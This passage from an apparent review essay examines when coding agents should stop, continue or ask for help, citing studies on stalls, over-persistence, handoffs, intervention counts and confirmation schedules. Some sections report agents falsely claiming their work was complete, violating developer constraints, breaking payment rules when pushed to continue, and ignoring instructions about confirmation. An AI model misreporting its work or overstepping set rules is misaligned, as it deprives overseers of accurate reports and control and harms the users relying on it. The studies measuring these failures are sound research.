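The tool also caused a few premature handoffs. In one of the temporary faults, the environment rejected two calls and then worked normally. With the tool available, agents called a human in 10 of 816 runs with this fault (1.2%) and submitted no code in any of those ten. GPT-5.6 Terra did this in nine of its 102 runs (8.8%) and Kimi in one. The other six models never did.

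All ten agents first met the fault while using the editing tool. Terra gave up in nine of the 15 runs where this happened, and in none of the 87 where a shell command failed first. It may have concluded that it couldn't edit anything, although it could have tried again or made the change with a shell command. But the researchers didn't choose at random which tool failed first, so the difference could have another cause.

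Across both temporary faults, Terra repaired 70.1% of tasks without the tool and 63.7% with it. That is 13 fewer repairs in 204 runs, so the nine handoffs can't explain the whole drop. With lasting barriers, the share of runs that ended before the agent had seen enough fell slightly, from 1.34% to 0.85%. The tool therefore prevented far more over-persistence than it caused premature handoffs, but that tradeoff might be worse for a team using Terra where brief faults are common.

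### Carrying on after the code is correct

An agent can also work too long when nothing is blocking it. This differs from over-persistence as defined above because the agent doesn't need help and only has to finish. Two studies from November 2026 measured how often this happens by saving versions of the code as the agent worked and later running them against tests the agent never saw.

In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) counted the steps between the first correct version of the code and the end of the run. If $F$ is the first correct step and $S$ is now the last step, the share of the run that comes after $F$ is $(S-F)/S$. In successful runs on SWE-bench Verified, the median share was 35% for Qwen3-Coder, 36% for GPT-6 Luna, 54% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 60% for Laguna-XS.2. That was only ten steps for Haiku but 57 for Laguna.

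Agents spent about half to two thirds of these steps checking their work. Some of this checking was useful, because an agent can't know that its code is correct until it has checked. The figures imply that Qwen3-Coder would have solved about 36% of the tasks, instead of 43.8%, if it had always submitted its first edit. But in 1% to 8% of the runs that reached a correct version, depending on the model and benchmark, the agent later broke it and ended with a wrong one.

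In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) waited until the project's tests first passed in a run, then asked the agent, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, whether it was ready to stop. It said yes in only 6–7% of 439 cases. In most cases it ignored the question and ran another check. In 61–72% of the cases where it continued, the code already passed the hidden tests.

In the remaining cases the code was still wrong, so continuing made some sense, but in that harness the agent went on to repair faulty code in only 2–6% of the runs in which its own tests had passed. In a second harness, SWE-agent, the same model worked longer and fixed more. Between the first passing test and the end of the run, 24 faulty versions became correct and three correct ones became faulty. Stopping SWE-agent at the first passing test would have lowered the share of solved tasks by 5.4 percentage points.

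Instructing the model to submit as soon as the relevant tests passed reduced costs by only 8.4%. A harness rule that ended the run once the tests had passed twice on the same code reduced them by 22.8%. The rule also lowered the share of solved tasks by one percentage point, though the experiment was too small to rule out a loss of more than two. Yang and colleagues tested only open models, with thinking turned off where possible, so leading commercial models may behave differently.

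One developer's experience suggests that at least one of them has a similar problem. In *Switching from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Made Me Less Productive*, Schmalbach writes that when he gave GPT-5.5 a task in Codex at bedtime, it would finish in an hour or two and stop. With the same kind of task and the same instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol was still working when he woke up. He writes that it "never decides that it is done" because it keeps finding something else to verify or related work to start. One overnight task used up the whole quota of a $200 subscription, and lowering the reasoning effort from "xhigh" to "high" made no real difference.

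This is a single account, and Schmalbach doesn't report when the requested work was complete. Sol could handle a blocked bug repair well and a large overnight job badly, which would explain why the account seems to conflict with ImpasseBench, where Sol never used up its budget against a lasting barrier. A bug repair has a clear end and an obstacle gives the agent a reason to stop, while a large overnight job may always have something left to improve.

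### Does a push to continue trade one fault for another?

When an agent decides whether to stop, the right choice depends on the state of the work:

| State of the work | Right choice | Wrong choice |
|---|---|---|
| Work remains and nothing blocks it | Continue | Stall or finish early |
| A fault may clear | Try again | Hand off prematurely |
| Only outside help can restore progress | Ask | Over-persist |
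| The work is complete and checked | Finish | Keep working |

A general instruction to keep going encourages the agent to continue in all four rows. Unless the agent can tell the cases apart, the instruction should help in the first two rows and do harm in the last two. If so, stalling and over-persistence are separate errors of judgement, and an instruction that reduces one could increase the other.

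The best evidence of harm comes from office work. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 open models tasks that they couldn't complete without breaking a rule, such as making a payment that still lacked a required signature. Nobody was available to approve an exception, so the agent had to stop and report the problem. The researchers ran each task with and without a push to continue, which consisted of instructions to finish the job and up to six messages sending the agent back to work.

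The push raised violations from 32.2% to 43.6% when the rule was in an internal document, and from 4.7% to 8.5% when the user had stated it. Half of the additional violations came before the harness had sent any message, so the opening instructions were enough to cause them. But the models differed greatly, and GLM 5.3 broke the documented rules in only 1.0% of tasks even with the push. Lee and colleagues also included tasks with no rule in the way, but ran them only without the push, so their results don't show whether the push made agents finish more of the work they were allowed to do.

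Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B to stop, using examples from its own runs. When the examples ended at the point where the tests had passed twice, the model's cost fell by about 30% and it solved almost as many tasks as before. When the examples ended at random earlier points, regardless of the evidence the model had seen, it learned to give up and solved only 2.2% of tasks, compared with about 63% before training.

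Reducing over-persistence doesn't have to cause many premature handoffs. ImpasseBench's tool reduced it greatly and caused only a few, probably because the tool's instructions specified when to use it. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) measures a related judgement, whether an agent asks for information missing from its task without asking needless questions. Its score combines the share of missing items the agent asks about with the share of its questions that are worth asking. An agent that asks 20 questions to find four missing items would score badly, and so would one that finds only one of the four. A model trained on this score improved on both shares and completed more tasks.

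None of these studies measured stalls and over-persistence in the same agents with and without a persistence instruction. ImpasseBench could hardly have detected a stall, because its harness ends a run only after three consecutive messages with no tool call. In Codex, the first such message would return control to the user. The benchmark also left out the models best known for stalling, such as GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.

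The missing experiment would run those models on ImpasseBench's tasks in a harness that stops at the first message without a tool call. It would compare a prompt with no persistence instruction, one with a general instruction to keep going, and one that says to keep going unless only outside help can restore progress. The researchers would count stalls on tasks without obstacles, premature handoffs on tasks with temporary faults, and over-persistence on tasks with lasting barriers. If the general instruction reduced stalls but increased over-persistence, that would confirm the trade-off, whereas if over-persistence stayed the same, developers could use the instruction with much less worry.

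Such a test would need many runs because some of these errors are rare. The researchers would need roughly 1,900 runs with temporary faults for each prompt to reliably detect a doubling of premature handoffs from 1.2% to 2.4%. ImpasseBench had 816 runs for each fault and tool setting. They would also have to decide how many needless questions are as bad as one wasted night. That depends on how much each error harms the user, as does the threshold for acting on an ambiguous request.

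## How much human prompting agents need in use

In most of the tests described so far, agents worked alone. In real use, a person is usually there to answer questions, correct mistakes and interrupt the agent, and several groups have counted these interactions in session records. In these sessions, agents typically work for less than a minute before control returns to the user. The counts are much less informative about stalls, because researchers seldom separate corrections from messages that only tell the agent to continue.

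### How long Claude Code works at a time

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed interactive Claude Code sessions and about a million tool calls that customers' agents made through the company's API. In Claude Code, it timed each turn from when Claude started working until it finished, stopped to ask a question or was interrupted by the user.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and changed little over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, a length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic infers that existing models could work independently for longer than users let them.

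That is plausible, but turn length is a poor measure of how much prompting an agent needs. A turn ends when Claude finishes the job or when it stops to ask "should I continue?", so turns can get shorter either because the agent stalls more often or because it works faster.

Three sources suggest that coding agents take about six to ten actions per user message on average, though the sources count actions slightly differently. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A typical session had about four turns, and each message led to about ten actions on average. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions that open-source developers agreed to publish. These contain about 229,000 user messages and 2 million tool calls, or roughly nine calls per message.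 *Codified Context* (2026) describes 283 sessions from a single project, in which each message led to about six agent steps.

Agents take more actions per message when the user knows the subject of the task. In the Anthropic data, a message from a novice led to about five actions and one from an expert to about 12. Much of this gap seems to reflect other differences between the sessions. After Anthropic controlled for the kind of work, its value and several other factors, each step up a five-point scale of expertise came with 9% more actions. That compounds to about 41% over the four steps from the bottom of the scale to the top, compared with a raw difference of 140%.

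### Questions and interruptions

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on automatic approval of everything in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more. They stopped Claude during about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times. (At ten actions per turn, the last and highest interrupt rate in Vanik's logs would be about 11%.)

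Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise as they gain experience, from checking each action in advance to letting Claude work and stepping in when something goes wrong. But the company acknowledges that experienced users may also take on harder tasks. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start.

Claude itself asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Interruptions also increased with difficulty, but more slowly, and Claude stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for these stops:

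| Why Claude stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval or confirmation before acting | 11% |

Stops to ask for a missing password were probably unavoidable, since only the user can supply it. The last group could include both "Shall I delete the old database?" and "Shall I go ahead and update the callers?" Anthropic didn't measure how many of the questions were necessary and warns that some may not have been.

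Baumann and colleagues found the opposite. In their Claude Code sessions, users interrupted in 4.5% of turns, while the agent asked for clarification in about 3%. They were surprised that their figure for questions was so much lower than Anthropic's. The two studies covered different groups of users and may also have defined stops differently. Anthropic's list includes stops to gather test results, for example, which a count of only clarification requests would leave out. It is therefore unsafe to generalize about whether Claude or its users stop the work more often.

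Interruptions are also a small part of the total. In about 46% of cases, the user's next message corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure. Baumann and colleagues conclude that agents may be gaining autonomy faster than they learn when to seek guidance. Asking questions wouldn't have prevented all those corrections, though, since an agent that is confidently wrong has no reason to ask. Despite the frequent corrections, an automated judge gave 87.5% of the sessions at least 50 out of 100 for how well the agent met the user's requests.

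### What counts as an intervention

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's own researchers use coding agents. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person an estimated 4–8 hours involved at least one intervention. OpenAI concludes that agents still need significant human steering, especially on complex work.

The figure is hard to interpret because the company doesn't define "intervention". A task where someone typed "continue" once may count the same as one with 20 corrections. Some interventions may also have been convenient rather than necessary, and the figure doesn't cover tasks that failed.

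Even a low rate of intervention can affect half of all long tasks. If there is an 11% chance that someone steps in during each hour's worth of work, the chance of getting through six hours' worth with no intervention is $0.89^6$, or about 50%. On that assumption, "over half" would mean roughly one intervention every nine hours' worth of work. The statement would also be true if people stepped in every ten minutes.

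Anthropic reports that among its own staff, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The published figures don't separate corrections from prompts to continue, so the fall could reflect fewer mistakes, fewer stalls or both.

Other researchers use narrower definitions. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026) examines agents that work on pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project. It counts comments addressed to Copilot that start a new session, and treats several comments before the same session as one intervention. A comment that said only "continue" would count if it set the agent working again. Under most other definitions it wouldn't:

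| Source | What the researchers count | Would a bare "continue" count? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, interruptions | The user stops Claude during a turn | No, because Claude has already stopped |
| Baumann and colleagues, pushback | The user corrects the agent, rejects its work or reports a failure | Probably not |
| Tang and colleagues, misalignment | The user objects to or corrects what the agent did | Only if the user also complains |
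| *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* | A comment starts a new agent session | Yes |
| OpenAI, interventions | Not defined | Unknown |

None of these sources gives a separate figure for "continue" messages, but data from Baumann and colleagues suggest a rough upper limit. They sorted user messages by purpose, such as debugging or writing tests, using only the text of each message. A bare "continue" states no purpose, so it would presumably fall into "other", which holds 31.5% of messages. The true share is probably far lower, because "other" also includes all the other messages that didn't fit a category.

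Counting follow-up messages alone would overstate how much prompting agents need. *Programming by Chat* (Tang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied 74,998 messages from developers using Cursor and GitHub Copilot, and found that people usually refine what they want over successive messages instead of specifying it all at the start. Much of this prompting would therefore continue even with a perfect agent.

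To measure stalls, researchers would need to sort the messages that follow each completed turn into new requests, corrections, answers to questions and messages that only tell the agent to continue. They would also need to read what the agent had just written, because "Yes, go ahead" might settle which of two designs to build or needlessly confirm something the user had already requested.

### What stalls cost

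A stall costs little if the user replies at once. If an agent works for $w$ minutes between stops and then waits $r$ minutes for a reply, the share of time it is active is

$$\frac{w}{w+r}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that a user takes 20 minutes to reply because they are in meetings or working on something else. An agent that works for 10 minutes between stops is active for 10 of every 30 minutes, or 33% of the time. If it works for 30 minutes between stops, it is active for 30 of every 50 minutes, or 60% of the time.

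Someone running ten such agents has to send 20 replies an hour in the first case, where each agent's full cycle takes 30 minutes. In the second case a cycle takes 50 minutes, so the person has to send 12. Longer runs therefore get more work done with fewer replies.

Replying faster also keeps agents active for more of the time, but the user has to reply more often. If agents work for 10 minutes and then wait 20 for a reply, the user can raise the active share to 50% by getting them to work for 20 minutes at a time or by replying within 10. The first option reduces the number of replies from 20 an hour to 15, while the second increases it to 30. For someone with many agents, fixing the stalls is much better than watching the screen more closely.

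Even a low rate of stalling can be a nuisance in long sessions. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) analysed a sample of GitHub Copilot traffic from June 2026 with 13 million sessions and 761 million model calls, or about 59 calls per session. If a hypothetical 1% of replies needlessly ended the turn, a 59-call session would have about a 45% chance of at least one stall. The sample probably includes many sessions much shorter than this average and a few much longer.

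### Skipped steps cost checking time

When an agent stalls, the user has to reply, but to catch skipped steps they have to check the agent's work, including work that turns out to be fine. If an agent skips a step in one task out of 20 and each check takes five minutes, the user spends an average of 100 minutes on checks for every omission they find.

An agent's own report can't reliably replace checking its work. In 22.58% of the 16,118 episodes that Tang and colleagues studied in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, the agent misreported the state of its work, usually by claiming success or completion too soon. In more than a quarter of those, or about 1,000 episodes, it also violated a constraint the developer had set. Typically, it said it had met a condition when the conversation showed it hadn't.

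The share of episodes with a false report grew between February 2025 and April 2026, while the overall rate of misalignment fell. Part of the growth may come from a shift towards command-line agents such as Claude Code, where false reports made up 26.66% of episodes, compared with 20.36% in code editors. Within each group, the upward trend was too weak to rule out chance.

When an agent stalls less, it finishes more work, and the user has more to check. Suppose ten agents each finish one task per hour of active work, each reply takes two minutes and each check takes five:

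| | Stops every 10 minutes | Stops every 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks finished per hour | 3.3 | 6 |
| Minutes per hour spent replying | 40 | 24 |
| Minutes per hour spent checking | 17 | 30 |
| Total minutes of attention per hour | 57 | 54 |

With these numbers, an agent that works three times as long between stops finishes 80% more tasks, but the user is almost as busy as before. Skipping the checks would save the user time, but they would then miss anything the agent left out.

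OpenAI reports that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour, and that more researchers were running at least four agents at once. People cannot closely watch that many agents while doing other work.

### How often should agents ask?

Developers want agents to ask in some situations and to decide for themselves in others. In *From Correctness to Collaboration*, Dong, Sampath and colleagues (2025) analysed 91 sets of rules that engineers at a large technology company had written for a coding agent. In some rules, the engineers told the agent to ask when it was stuck, unsure or short of information, or to present a plan for approval before carrying it out. In others, they told it to work out the user's intent from the code and the request, and to run builds and tests without a reminder.

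Engineers write these rules when the agent's normal behaviour bothers them, so a rule asking for more questions may only mean that this agent asked too few, not that engineers generally prefer more. Agents also don't always follow the rules. Tang and colleagues found that some agents kept asking for confirmation after the developer had told them not to, and others marked tasks as done without the approval the developer required.

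OpenAI and Anthropic give similar guidance in the general principles they publish for their models. In its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models to weigh the downsides of a wrong assumption against the downsides of asking. If the user is away during a long task, OpenAI prefers that they do as much as they can on clearly recorded assumptions instead of waiting to begin. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic also treats waiting for a person as a real drawback on long tasks, and tells Claude to look for ways to keep working in the meantime. Anthropic says a pause is most likely to be worthwhile just before a potentially destructive action.

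The main argument for questions is that they bring in a person when the agent is uncertain, even if nobody is watching. Anthropic calls such stops "an important kind of oversight" and trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous. This matters more on complex tasks, which people supervise less. On the company's programming interface, 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks showed some human involvement, compared with 67% for complex ones. Both figures are probably too high because Claude tended to see human involvement where there was none. Results from ImpasseBench also support the argument, since its tool for calling a human greatly reduced wasted work when agents were truly stuck.

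But this kind of oversight depends on the agent recognising its uncertainty. It doesn't catch work that an agent wrongly believes is complete, which is common in Tang and colleagues' episodes. A company that counted questions as a safety measure could also reward needless ones.

Critics argue that frequent questions train people to approve actions without reading them. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of tool calls on its API, or one in 125, were irreversible. A user who had to approve every call would approve about 124 reversible actions for each irreversible one, and might approve that one out of habit. If an agent took ten actions per message and asked only before irreversible ones, it would interrupt about once every 12 messages, and each question would be more likely to be worth answering.

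The evidence for this habit is indirect, because the growing use of automatic approval shows that many people stop wanting to approve each action, but not that they had stopped reading what they approved. Anthropic's advice to policymakers is still sensible. The company argues against requiring a person to approve every action, because such rules create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It recommends checking whether people can monitor an agent and intervene effectively.

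An agent that asks too rarely can also lose its user's trust. Oh, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, put 30 people through scenarios in which an agent offered help they hadn't requested. Participants had preferences about how far it should go by itself, from preparing material to suggesting a change or making it. After one mismatch, their trust fell sharply even if the result was correct, and it didn't necessarily recover when the agent behaved as they wanted again. The effect may be weaker for ordinary coding, because unrequested help is a harder case than a task the user has assigned. Still, the finding suggests that an agent deciding whether to act on an ambiguous request should consider the possible loss of trust as well as the time needed to undo the work.

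### An experiment on when to confirm

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, looked for a middle ground between having users confirm every step and having them confirm only at the end. They first watched eight people supervise agents on five general computer tasks, such as booking travel and turning scanned invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven of the eight disliked confirming only at the end, because an early mistake could spoil everything after it. They didn't want constant checks either, and one said that if they had to check every step, "I'd rather do it myself".

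Participants usually handled an error by looking at the result, going through the history from the beginning to find the mistake, correcting it and having the agent redo the later steps. Zhou and colleagues built a model that estimates how long this takes and places the confirmation points to minimize the expected total time.

They then tested it with 48 people, each of whom used both the model's confirmation points and a single confirmation at the end. Intermediate confirmation reduced average completion time by 13.54%, and 39 of 48 participants (81%) preferred it. The test didn't include an agent that asks when it is unsure, so it doesn't show that scheduled checks are better than that approach.

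A simplified version of the calculation shows how the best interval depends on the agent. Suppose each step takes one minute and has a probability $q$ of containing an error, and each check takes $c$ minutes and always finds the error. If the user checks every $k$ steps, checking costs $c/k$ minutes per step. An error wastes about half an interval on average, which adds $qk/2$. The total

$$\frac{c}{k} + \frac{qk}{2}$$

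is lowest when

$$k = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{q}}$$

If each check takes one minute and the agent has an 8% chance of error per step, the user should check every five steps. The best interval is ten steps if the chance of error falls to 2%, and 20 steps if it falls to 0.5%. The chance of error therefore has to fall to a quarter of its previous level before the user can check half as often. The formula assumes that the user reads the work, since approving it unread takes time without finding any errors.

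So far the calculation assumes that the user is present. If they take 20 minutes to reply and the agent does nothing meanwhile, a one-minute check takes 21 minutes. With a 2% chance of error, the best interval between checks then rises from ten steps to about 46, so a schedule that suits a user at the keyboard would stop the agent far too often when they are away. OpenAI suggests a tool for GPT-6.2 that lets it ask questions without ending its turn. This would avoid much of the wait, so the agent could ask more often.
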